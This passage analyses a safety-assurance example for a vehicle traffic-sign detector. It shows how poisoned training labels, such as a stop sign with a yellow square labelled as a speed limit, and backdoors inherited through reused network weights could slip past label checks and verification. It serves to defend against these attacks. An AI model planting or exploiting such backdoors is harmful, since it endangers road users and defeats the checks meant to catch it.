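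The developers must then show that the detector works across a range of conditions. Hawkins lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four angles of glare, three levels of light, three of obscuration and three of damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. A sticker might count as obscuration, but the smallest nonzero level is 10%, and a Post-it covers about 1% of a stop sign 75 centimetres wide.

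After that, the developers assemble the data, train the model and verify it. At each step, they gather evidence of quality and leave somebody's honesty unexamined:

| Step | Evidence in Hawkins's example | Whom the argument trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting pictures | About 52,000 pictures from German roads, from which the developers remove signs not used in Britain | Whoever collected and stored the pictures |
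| Labelling | Trained staff, and random checks of the boxes drawn around signs | The people who label and check |
| Filling gaps | Generative AI adds rain and glare, and people check samples | The supplier of the generative model |
| Choosing initial weights | The network comes from a self-driving lorry that meets similar driving conditions | Everyone who trained or stored the lorry's network |
| Verification | People outside the development team assemble the test pictures | The makers of the testing and verification tools |

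Random checks of the labels could expose poisoning. If 50 of the 52,000 pictures were poisoned, a reviewer who looked at 500 would have about a 38% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer would need to check the name given to each sign as well as the box drawn around it. They would also need to investigate why a stop sign with a yellow square was labeled as a speed limit, because correcting only that label would leave the other 49 poisoned pictures in place.

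The reused weights are the weakest point. Hawkins justifies reusing them on the grounds that the lorry and the car meet similar scenes, so the old weights should be close to the new ones. That is a good reason to expect faster training, but a backdoor is also more likely to survive in weights that change little. The developers train many candidate models and select the one with the best balance between missed and false detections. If all the candidates start from the lorry's weights, they can all inherit the same backdoor.

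The verification team is independent and looks for difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. It also uses DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification, to find how much haze the detector can tolerate. This provides good evidence about haze, but Hawkins describes no separate check for unintended functionality, even though the same chapter requires one. The example also does not mention attackers, poisoning or backdoors. Hawkins intends the example to illustrate the process and states that it does not address every requirement.

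An assessor could close some of these gaps within the specification. The developers could add a claim that nobody planted a behaviour in the lorry's network, and support it with a provenance record from the supplier. Without that record, the only evidence for the claim is the supplier's word. ISO requires developers to tell the vehicle team about any safety requirement that the AI system does not fully meet, and an honest developer could use the same channel to report that they have taken the absence of a backdoor on trust. Hawkins's vehicle has several parallel channels of information, so its designers could then add a map-based braking monitor.
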